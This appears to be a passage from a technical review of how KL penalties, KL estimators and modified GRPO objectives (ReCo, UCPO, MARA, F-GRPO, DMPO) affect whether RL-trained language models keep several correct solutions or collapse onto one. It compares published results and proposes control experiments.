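C has lost more than half its reference probability, yet both penalties push it more weakly than any other output, even the wrong answer. KL(π‖π₀) also pushes B up more than C, which widens B's lead over C when that lead is already larger than in the reference model. Most of the upward push from KL(π₀‖π) goes to the wrong answer.

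At this point GRPO's reward term widens ln(p_A/p_B) at a rate of 0.079, while the two penalties shrink it at rates of 0.33β and 0.63β. With β = 0.04, the penalties offset about a sixth and a third of the reward's effect, respectively. With β = 0.001, each offsets less than a hundredth, so the run should concentrate almost as much as one with no penalty.

The reward's effect on the shares disappears along with the errors, and from then on the penalty should slowly restore the reference shares. How slowly depends on the update rule. Under the natural gradient, the penalty on KL(π‖π₀) gives

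d/dt ln(p_a/p_b) = −β × ln[(p_a/p_b) / (π₀a/π₀b)]

No factor of p appears here, so the log-ratio returns to its reference value at the same relative speed no matter how rare one of the answers has become.

Suppose a prompt has only two outputs, both correct. The reference model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and training has reduced the second to 0.1%. At β = 0.04, the penalty takes about 17 units of training time to raise it back to 1% under the natural gradient. Under the logit gradient, it takes about 2,900 units with KL(π‖π₀) and about 300 with KL(π₀‖π). For comparison, GRPO needed 12 units to reach 99% accuracy in the four-answer example.

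This may explain why nearly all of GX-Chen and colleagues' penalised runs ended on a single answer, although the optimum keeps both. However, the estimate assumes one logit per answer, and an optimiser such as Adam could cancel part of the factor pᵢ.

### What the code penalises

Training code has to estimate the KL divergence from samples. Writing r for π(y)/π₀(y), the three common estimates are:

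- k1 = ln r
- k2 = ½(ln r)²
- k3 = ln r + 1/r − 1

When samples come from the current policy, the estimates k1 and k3 equal KL(π‖π₀) on average. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that they can still give the wrong gradient when used as loss terms. Changing the policy changes both the value of the formula for each output and the probability of sampling that output, but automatic differentiation of the estimate accounts only for the change in the formula.

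For k1, the gradient is ∇ln π(y), which averages to zero. Adding k1 to the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty, even though the logged KL value still looks plausible. k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but its gradient is correct. For k3, the ln r part again averages to zero, and the 1/r part contributes −(π₀/π)∇ln π. This averages to −Σ π₀∇ln π over the policy's samples, which is the gradient of KL(π₀‖π). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three results, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) identifies k3 in the loss as the version used in common GRPO implementations.

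The choice between k3 and the correct gradient seems to matter little while the policy stays close to the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH problems with β = 0.001, and the two methods gave about the same reward for a given drift. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, whose distribution was far from the smaller model's at the start. The correct gradient steadily lowered KL(π‖π₀), while k3 made little progress.

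In the four-answer example, the policy at 99% accuracy is not close to the reference in this sense. KL(π‖π₀) is 0.84 and KL(π₀‖π) is 1.75, of which 1.61 comes from the change in accuracy.

k3 also protects rare answers only on average. If C has fallen from 0.05 to 0.001, it appears once in about 1,000 samples and then enters the gradient with a weight of about 50. Most groups contain no C and do almost nothing for it. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which trains language models that don't generate strictly from left to right, reports severe instability and gradient spikes with k3. Training was stable with k2, and with k1 the policy drifted unchecked.

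Applying the penalty token by token also leaves out part of the gradient. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that an early token affects how much drift accumulates later, which differentiating each token's own penalty ignores. Suppose algebra solutions have drifted by 0.5 after their opening token and geometry solutions haven't drifted at all. The full gradient counts that 0.5 against opening with algebra, but the usual per-token penalty does not. The per-token penalty misses nothing if training has changed only the choice of opening, because there is then no later drift.

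A report that a KL penalty failed to preserve variety is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which KL estimate was used and where the penalty entered the loss.

### Six penalty strengths on problems with countable solutions

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested the penalty on ModeBench. What counts as a distinct solution there depends on the domain:

- In graph colouring, it is the assignment of colours.
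- In Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, it is the arithmetic expression, ignoring changes of order that make no difference.
- In the Python problems, it is the list of values that the function returns on fixed inputs.
- In MathIR, where the model solves an equation by picking operations from a menu, it is the sequence of equations along the way.
- In PantryPlan, it is the set of ingredients in a snack that meets nutritional limits.

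Two programs with different text but the same outputs therefore count as one solution. The variety score is the chance that two correct outputs differ. It uses only prompts with at least two correct outputs and weights them equally.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B using Dr. GRPO with penalty weights β of 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They compared these runs with replay, which stores one example of each distinct correct solution found during training and keeps training on all of them equally. The table shows results for the strongest penalty in two domains.

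| Domain | Training | Variety score | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | Penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR | Penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

In PantryPlan, the penalty beat replay on both measures. The starting model already had a variety score of 0.91, so staying close to it was a good way to keep many solutions. In MathIR, the penalty kept slightly more variety than replay, but the model solved far fewer problems. In graph colouring, none of the six penalty strengths matched replay's combination of variety and accuracy.

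The starting accuracy could explain much of this contrast. At β = 0.3, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 28. A prompt that starts at 20% accuracy can reach 88%, but one that starts at 0.1% can reach only 2.7%, which gives a pass@8 of 20%. So a penalty strong enough to keep the shares stable can also prevent a weak model from learning the task.

These values of β don't carry over directly to ordinary GRPO, which divides the reward by its standard deviation, while Dr. GRPO does not. The standard deviation is 0.1 at 99% accuracy, so near that point the same β has about ten times as much influence relative to the reward in Dr. GRPO as in ordinary GRPO.

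Replay avoids the conflict because it pulls only towards correct answers. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' simplified model, with k stored solutions and a replay weight λ, the push on a stored solution with probability p is λ(1/k − p), which stays positive as p approaches zero. The push from KL(π₀‖π) has the same form, but replay replaces the reference model with an equal split among known correct solutions. But replay can't protect a solution that training never found, whereas the reference model gives every solution some probability.

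### Reversing the penalty

If the main drawback of KL(π₀‖π) is that it brings back the starting model's errors, one remedy is to apply the penalty only to prompts where that model makes few errors. To find these prompts, *The Choice of Divergence* sampled eight outputs per prompt from the starting model before training. For prompts the model solved nearly every time, training used only the penalty, computed on stored correct outputs, and for the rest it used the reward with no penalty.

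They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries using the Bird collection, then tested it on Bird, on a second query collection (Spider) and on mathematics. The mathematics column averages pass@k over six benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

| Training | Bird, single greedy answer | Bird pass@16 | Spider pass@16 | Mathematics pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
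| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| KL(π‖π₀) penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| KL(π₀‖π) penalty on solved prompts | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

On the training task, the two penalties preserved coverage equally well. KL(π₀‖π) did better only on the other two tasks, so its advantage is better evidence about forgetting than about concentration among correct answers. The paper also reports that models trained with KL(π‖π₀) settled on a single style of solution while those trained with KL(π₀‖π) used several, which is relevant to how probability is divided among correct answers.

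The direction of the divergence probably doesn't explain this method's results. When KL(π₀‖π) is estimated from stored correct samples from the starting model, its gradient is the same as that of one-off RFT, so the method amounts to GRPO on hard prompts and RFT on easy ones. Answer C keeps appearing in the stored data, however rarely the policy produces it.

Another experiment used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative to KL divergence, and varied which prompts received the penalty. Applying the penalty only to the 692 of 8,958 prompts that the starting model solved in all eight attempts still gave a pass@16 of 87.2% on Spider. Applying both the penalty and the reward to every prompt raised this to 90.3%, but single-answer accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, below that of GRPO without a penalty.

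Yao and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with k3-type penalties that included later drift. KL(π‖π₀) had higher pass@16 than KL(π₀‖π) on five of six benchmarks and a higher average (52.4% against 47.8%). They suggest KL(π₀‖π) kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

The two results are compatible. Yao and colleagues estimated KL(π₀‖π) from the current policy's own outputs, so the penalty depends on rare samples with very large weights. They also didn't limit the penalty to prompts the starting model already solved, so it pushes the policy back toward the reference model's errors. Where the samples come from and which prompts carry the penalty may well matter more than the direction of the KL divergence. To test the direction alone, an experiment would keep the prompts the same and compute exact divergences in a small model, which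 avoids the sampling problem.

### Training with no penalty at all

If β is set to zero, developers don't need to keep a second model in memory, but the effect on coverage varies. The table shows Yao and colleagues' pass@16 results, averaged over their six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 47.5% | 55.6% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 49.5% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
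| GRPO, per-token penalty in the loss | 50.9% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| GRPO, penalty including later drift | 52.2% | 66.6% | 72.6% |

The usual penalty helped the 4-billion-parameter model considerably but slightly hurt the largest one, for which a penalty that also counted later drift worked much better. Subtracting the KL term from the reward before GRPO's normalisation caused training to collapse at all three sizes. Pass@16 rose well above the starting model's even without a penalty, so these runs don't suggest that a penalty is essential for coverage, but they don't measure how probability is divided among outputs.

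Another argument for setting β to zero is that training on fresh samples already limits drift. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO without a penalty on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At similar accuracy on the new task, models trained with GRPO lost much less of their earlier ability. On the science questions, the paper also tested a method that trains only on the policy's own correct samples, and it caused about as little drift as GRPO. A method that used stored correct and wrong outputs behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The lower drift therefore seems to come from fresh samples rather than from penalties on wrong outputs. Lambert calls this effect implicit regularisation.

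Drift on the new task, measured by KL(π₀‖π), also predicted how much the model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and 71% in the language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, and a larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting.

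Shenfeld and colleagues present a theorem that policy gradient training converges to the error-free policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀). In the four-answer example, this is the 60/30/10 policy, so the theorem would rule out concentration if it applied to ordinary gradient steps. But it assumes that each training step restricts the policy to its correct outputs and then fits the model fully to the result. An ordinary gradient step goes only part of the way towards that fit, and with one logit per answer, repeated steps move the policy towards always answering A.

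Their digit experiment also suggests that reinforcement learning does not fully minimize the distance from the starting model. Any even label counts as correct for an even digit, so the researchers could calculate the error-free labels closest to the starting model. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Recording how the network divided its probability among the correct labels would show directly whether reinforcement learning had concentrated it.

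If a model drifts less from the reference model than it would in supervised training, that isn't evidence that it kept the reference model's probability for each answer. A model that always gives answer A has drifted less than one that copies a teacher who always gives C, even though both now give only one answer.

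## What changes to the training objective reveal about the cause

A KL penalty discourages every kind of departure from the reference model, so its effect on variety reveals little about why variety disappears. Researchers have also made narrower changes to GRPO, each aimed at one suspected cause. If variety returns after a change that removes only the suspected cause, that cause probably contributed to the loss. Few of the changes isolate a single cause, and some may work for reasons other than those proposed.

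### Giving likely answers less weight

In ordinary GRPO, an answer that appears three times in a group contributes to the update three times. Dividing each contribution by the answer's probability would cancel this effect of frequency on average. Sinha and colleagues do this by replacing the reward r(y) with r(y)/π(y). The average of r(y)/π(y) over the policy's samples is the sum of r(y) over all outputs, which doesn't depend on the policy, so the method has to treat the divisor as a fixed weight when taking the gradient. The update is then the gradient of Σ r(y) ln π(y), a sum that is highest when each output's probability is proportional to its reward. In the four-answer example, that gives A, B and C a probability of one third each and D zero.

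Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCo*, apply a similar idea to GRPO. In a group of G outputs, the expected number of copies of y is G × π(y), so they multiply each output's advantage by

1 / (G × π̄(y))

where π̄(y) is the geometric mean of the output's token probabilities. They also replace GRPO's token ratio p/p_old with p(1 − p) / [p_old(1 − p_old)]. The table shows pass@64 averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

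| Model | Before training | GRPO | ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.5% | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.4% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7% | 46.2% | 57.5% |

The gain holds in both model families, although ReCo still ends below the starting model on Llama. On mathematics, ReCo's single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) was about the same as GRPO's. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, pass@1 rose from 61.9% to 72.2% and pass@64 from 74.1% to 88.8%.

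Park and colleagues also tested the two changes separately on the smallest model. The output weight alone raised average pass@64 from 65.8% to 68.1%, and the token ratio alone raised it to 67.7%. Each change helps, but these results don't confirm the researchers' explanation of why.

The main problem is that π̄(y) mostly measures the model's average confidence in its wording, so it is a poor proxy for how often the policy produces a solution. Suppose two 100-token solutions differ in probability only at the first token, which selects the method and has probability 0.60 in one and 0.10 in the other. The policy produces the first solution six times as often, but its π̄ is only 1.8% higher, so ReCo gives the two nearly the same weight. Park and colleagues avoid using the full probability because it would favour long outputs.

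Nor would the exact probability necessarily help, because ReCo also reweights wrong outputs. With one logit per answer, dividing each advantage by the answer's exact probability changes ln(p_a/p_b) at a rate proportional to

−(p_a − p_b) × (sum of the advantages of all possible answers)

At 50% accuracy, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. With three correct answers and one wrong, the advantages sum to +2 and A's lead shrinks. With three correct and 17 wrong, they sum to −14 and A's lead grows, because the many rare errors receive very large penalties. Sinha and colleagues' version avoids this by giving wrong outputs no weight.

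The output weight also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. With eight samples per prompt and the token entropies that Park and colleagues report, a typical weight is between 0.15 and 0.23. They left the KL strength at 0.001, so the penalty's relative strength increased by a factor of four to seven. The penalty was probably still too weak to matter much, but a run that gave every output the same small weight would test this.

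The new token ratio measures only the change since the policy drew the batch, which differs slightly from Park and colleagues' claim that it favours positions where other tokens remain plausible. A token whose probability has stayed at 0.99 gets a ratio of 1, and so does one that has stayed at 0.50. If the first token rises to 0.995, its ratio falls to 0.50, whereas GRPO's would be 1.005. The new ratio therefore slows the rise of tokens that are becoming nearly certain.

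ReCo produced more varied outputs than GRPO by several measures, mostly of wording. At the end of training, 95% of the 7-billion-parameter model's outputs for a prompt had distinct first 300 characters under ReCo, compared with 66% under GRPO. In one example, the model trained with GRPO used the same theorem in all eight attempts at a triangle problem, while the model trained with ReCo used three approaches. But two of these are algebraically equivalent, and the third assumes a symmetrical triangle, which happens to give the right answer. The third would not count as an additional strategy under Yu and colleagues' definition, which requires valid reasoning.

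ReCo's reward also rose more slowly during training, so some of its advantage after the same number of steps could come from having improved the reward less by that point.

### Rewarding unlikely proofs

He and colleagues use an output's rank instead of its probability. They order the 32 proofs in a group from most to least likely under the current policy and multiply the reward of each correct proof by

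1 − 0.25 × (32 − rank)/32

The most likely proof, if correct, gets a reward of about 0.75 and the least likely one about 1. Wrong proofs still get zero.

On easy theorems, training makes the most likely correct proof less likely, although He et al. write that correctness still determines the direction of each update. Once about 28 of the 32 proofs are correct, the group's average reward exceeds 0.75, and the most likely correct proof has a negative advantage. This may help variety, but it does more than reduce a bias.

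Every modified run also used a KL strength of 0.10, compared with 0.02 in the default GRPO run, and some took two or three gradient passes over each batch. The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each run solved in one pass through them.

| Training | KL strength | Passes per batch | Theorems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 0.02 | 1 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 0.10 | 2 | 8,008 |
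| Unlikeliness reward | 0.10 | 1 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 0.10 | 2 | 8,065 |

The two runs with two passes per batch are the only pair that differs only in the reward. In that comparison, the unlikeliness reward adds 57 theorems. The gain over default GRPO is 163, but that figure also includes the effect of the stronger penalty. He and colleagues found that the stronger penalty alone did not improve pass@k much.

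Extra passes help because the first gradient steps push likely proofs past GRPO's clipping limit, after which only the less likely ones still contribute. This effect doesn't depend on the reward, which supports the researchers' view that the bias comes from the optimisation process.

The most direct evidence is that, with the new reward and two passes, training became more likely to reinforce rare correct proofs than common ones, reversing the earlier pattern. Coverage on the held-out theorems also rose at large k but fell slightly at one and two attempts. These results come from one model and one task, and some of the effect may come from a preference for longer proofs.

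### Asking for an even split

If concentration occurs because the objective doesn't distinguish between correct answers, adding a preference should prevent it. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (UCPO) adds a penalty for departing from an equal split among correct answers:

ln ρ − τ × KL(equal split‖current shares)

The paper proves that the best policy under its objective makes no errors and gives every correct answer the same probability. The objective's gradient weights each correct answer by a mixture of its current share of the probability on correct answers and an equal share. At τ = 0.2, the setting used in the experiments, three correct answers with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% get weights of about 55%, 31% and 15%.

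How quickly this takes effect depends on the accuracy. With one logit per answer, the gradient of the objective gives

d/dt ln(p_a/p_b) = (1 − τ − ρ) × (A's share − B's share)

where a and b are A and B. At τ = 0.2, A's lead keeps growing until accuracy reaches 80%, and only then starts to shrink.

The rule used for language models is weaker than this. It divides GRPO's total positive advantage according to the new weights and leaves the penalties on wrong outputs unchanged. On average, each correct answer then receives 80% of the push it gets under GRPO, plus an amount that is equal for all correct answers. The equal amounts cancel in the ratio, so A's lead still grows, but 20% more slowly than under GRPO at the same probabilities. When every output in a group is correct, there is no advantage to divide, so the rule does not restore the balance.

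The weights also depend on the probability of each whole output, and for long solutions these probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude. If the code follows the formula literally, almost all of the weight meant to treat correct outputs equally goes to the least likely correct output in the group. With five correct outputs, that output gets about 1.8 times GRPO's advantage and the other four get 0.8 times. This weighting is closer to the unlikeliness reward than to an even split between strategies.

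The table compares UCPO with GRPO and with an entropy bonus, which increases the advantage at uncertain tokens. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Pass@1: GRPO | Pass@1: UCPO | Pass@64: GRPO | Pass@64: entropy bonus | Pass@64: UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
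| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 72.4% | 73.2% |

UCPO maintained single-attempt accuracy on the two larger models but lowered it by two points on the smallest. All three are Qwen models or derived from them. The paper doesn't give the starting models' scores, so the table can't show whether UCPO recovered lost coverage or added to what the starting models had.

The entropy bonus nearly matches UCPO's coverage on the 7-billion-parameter models, although it doesn't target the split among correct answers. Among correct solutions, the share of equations that didn't appear in other solutions to the same problem was 0.182 for GRPO, 0.181 for the entropy bonus and 0.215 for UCPO. Both the bonus and UCPO therefore helped the model solve more problems, but only UCPO made its correct solutions more varied. This is better evidence than the pass@64 scores that UCPO changes how probability is split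 among correct answers, though different equations don't always mean a different solution method.

### Counting similar answers together

An equal split among outputs isn't the same as an equal split among ideas. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar propose a diversity term that takes similarity into account:

h × entropy − c × Σ p_a p_b k(a, b)

Here k(a, b) measures how similar two answers are, and h and c set the strength of the two parts. A checker restricts the second part to correct answers, so the policy gains nothing from varied mistakes.

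Suppose A and B are two wordings of one method, with a similarity of 1, and C is a different method, with a similarity of 0 to both. Among error-free policies, the similarity penalty is lowest when the two methods are equally likely. A small amount of entropy then splits the first method's probability evenly between A and B, giving A, B and C probabilities close to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. UCPO would give each answer a probability of one third, so it would use the first method twice as often as the second.

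Entropy alone is much less selective. If the reward for a correct answer is 1 and h = 0.1, the optimal probability of each wrong answer is e⁻¹⁰ times that of a correct one, or about 1 in 22,000. One wrong answer is therefore negligible, but a million together would be 45 times as likely as one correct answer, and language models can produce far more than a million wrong outputs.

The similarity penalty can also weaken the preference for correct answers if c is too large. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar show that the ratio of a wrong answer's probability to that of a correct answer a is about

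exp( −[1 − 2c Σ k(a, b) p_b] / h )

They therefore advise keeping 2c Σ k(a, b) p_b below 1. Their argument for the diversity term is theoretical, and its success in a language model would depend on whether k can distinguish a new method from a new wording of the same method.

### Training less on easy prompts

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, reduce the updates on prompts that the policy already solves. They multiply every advantage in a group by

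(1 − fraction of correct outputs)^γ

with γ set to 0.5 or 1. All correct outputs in a group still get the same weight, so on a single prompt with one logit per answer, F-GRPO follows the same path as GRPO and has the same shares at the same accuracy. Any benefit has to come from moving less far along that path on easy prompts, from how prompts affect each other, or from sampling noise.

The first possibility fits the earlier calculations well. In large groups at 90% accuracy, F-GRPO with γ = 1 reduces the factor that drives A's lead from 0.33 under GRPO to 0.033. At 99% accuracy, it reduces the factor from 0.10 to 0.001. F-GRPO therefore slows training most during the final stage, when the exact path loses most of its variety.

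Plyusov and colleagues have a different explanation, based on groups that produce an update but contain no copy of a rare correct answer. If that answer has probability q, the chance of such a group among N outputs is

(1 − q)^N − (ρ − q)^N − (1 − ρ)^N

For C in the example, the risk is 45% with two outputs, 66% with eight and 19% with 32. It is highest at intermediate sizes because very small groups often produce no update and large groups usually include C. However, F-GRPO doesn't change which answers a group contains, so its success doesn't test this explanation.

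Plyusov and colleagues ran a more direct test by varying the group size with Qwen2.5-7B. They also tried a KL penalty. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Outputs per prompt | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 8 | 37.2% | 72.0% |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

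Increasing the number of outputs from eight to 32 raised both accuracy and coverage. This is evidence that missed answers matter, and it is stronger than d'Aliberti and colleagues' comparison of 16 outputs with 24. However, it measures coverage of problems, not how probability is shared among each problem's solutions.

The result for groups of two may also have another explanation. Every mixed group of two has the same standard deviation, so GRPO's extra weight on easy prompts disappears and the expected update becomes ∇ρ. The factor driving A's lead is then only 0.10 at 90% accuracy, so small groups already have part of F-GRPO's effect.

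F-GRPO changes only one part of the training rule, so it is one of the cleaner experiments. Across three models and three base algorithms, it raised average pass@256 on mathematics in all nine comparisons. The gain ranged from 0.1 points with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math to 8.1 points with DAPO, a GRPO variant, on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Pass@1 mostly stayed the same or rose, but fell by 1.5 points in one case. The researchers chose γ by average pass@1 on mathematics, so the comparison may slightly favor F-GRPO on that measure.

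When Lochab and colleagues ran F-GRPO as a baseline for UCPO, it raised pass@64 on all three models but hardly changed the variety of equations in correct solutions (0.184 against 0.182). So easy prompts seem to affect how many problems a model can solve more than how many ways it solves each one.

### Changing the target distribution

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimum itself is too concentrated, so they change the reward until all good answers have the same probability at the optimum. Under exponential tilting, two answers are equally likely when r(y) + β ln π₀(y) is the same for both. Their method, MARA, picks a good answer that the reference model finds likely as an anchor and raises the rewards of the other good answers to match. If the anchor is A and all rewards are equal, the bonus is

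β × ln[π₀(A)/π₀(y)]

At β = 0.05, B's reward becomes 1.035 and C's 1.090, and the optimum gives A, B and C equal probability.

When rewards are equal, the bonus exactly cancels the part of the KL penalty that favours answers with high probability under the reference model. Among the correct answers, only an entropy bonus of strength β remains. So MARA, UCPO and the similarity term all change the objective's preference among correct answers.

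This also limits what we can learn about the cause from MARA. At β = 0.001, C's bonus is less than 0.002, and MARA pulls towards an even split as weakly as the original penalty does. If the optimum is the problem, MARA should work at any β with enough training, but if the problem is the path to the optimum, it should work only when β is large enough to counter the growing lead.

GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased variety without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. It worked with the KL penalty in either direction, while neither penalty alone achieved this. The result supports their view that the direction of the penalty isn't the main issue, but an entropy bonus on good answers should also help if the feedback loop is the cause.

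Long outputs complicate the method. If two correct solutions have log-probabilities of −100 and −160 under the reference model, the bonus for the second is 60β. At β = 0.05, this bonus is 3, which is three times the reward for being correct. Yet the gap in log-probability may reflect only length or unusual wording.

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) blame the concentration on the "mode-seeking" direction of the KL divergence. They conclude that GRPO targets a single best output because it has no entropy bonus. But when several outputs tie for the highest reward, the limit they take splits probability equally among those outputs.

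DMPO adds a second loss to GRPO. Within each group, it computes a target proportional to exp(reward/temperature) and computes the policy's preferences from the average log-probability per token. The loss is the squared difference between the two. For 400-token solutions, using one method six times as often as another raises this average by only 0.0045, so the difference in frequency barely affects the loss. Matching the target also doesn't make the policy sample solutions in proportion to it, although the DMPO paper states that it does.

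Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on optimisation problems such as finding short routes, where better solutions earn higher rewards. DMPO raised average solution quality, relative to a standard solver, from 40.1% to 43.9% on text problems and from 38.4% to 43.1% on visual ones. Average accuracy on mathematics rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. A policy could achieve these gains by concentrating on better solutions. Li and colleagues didn't report pass@k, and DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's. GRPO's answers shrank to under 200 tokens while DMPO's stayed near 400, so preventing overly short answers could explain much of the gain.

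An ablation weakens the case further. Training on the matching loss alone gave a solution quality of 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO alone. This suggests that matching the target isn't sufficient by itself, but the comparison is tentative because the ablation table seems to mix results from the text and visual problems.

### A control for the explanations

The F-GRPO experiments show that a gain in coverage is weak evidence of what caused it. On the same model, smaller groups, larger groups (of 32), a KL penalty and lower weights on easy prompts each raised pass@256 by at least six points. All but the larger groups can slow training on nearly solved prompts. The larger groups speed it up, so they must help in some other way, perhaps by missing fewer rare answers.

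A shuffled control would test whether a weighting scheme improves variety because it protects rare answers. The researcher would compute the ReCo or UCPO weights as usual, then assign them at random among the correct outputs in each group. This keeps the size and spread of the weights but removes their link to probability. If variety improves just as much, protecting rare answers does not explain the improvement. The comparison should also include plain GRPO stopped at the same training accuracy, and replay of stored solutions, which protects rare answers without estimating their probability.
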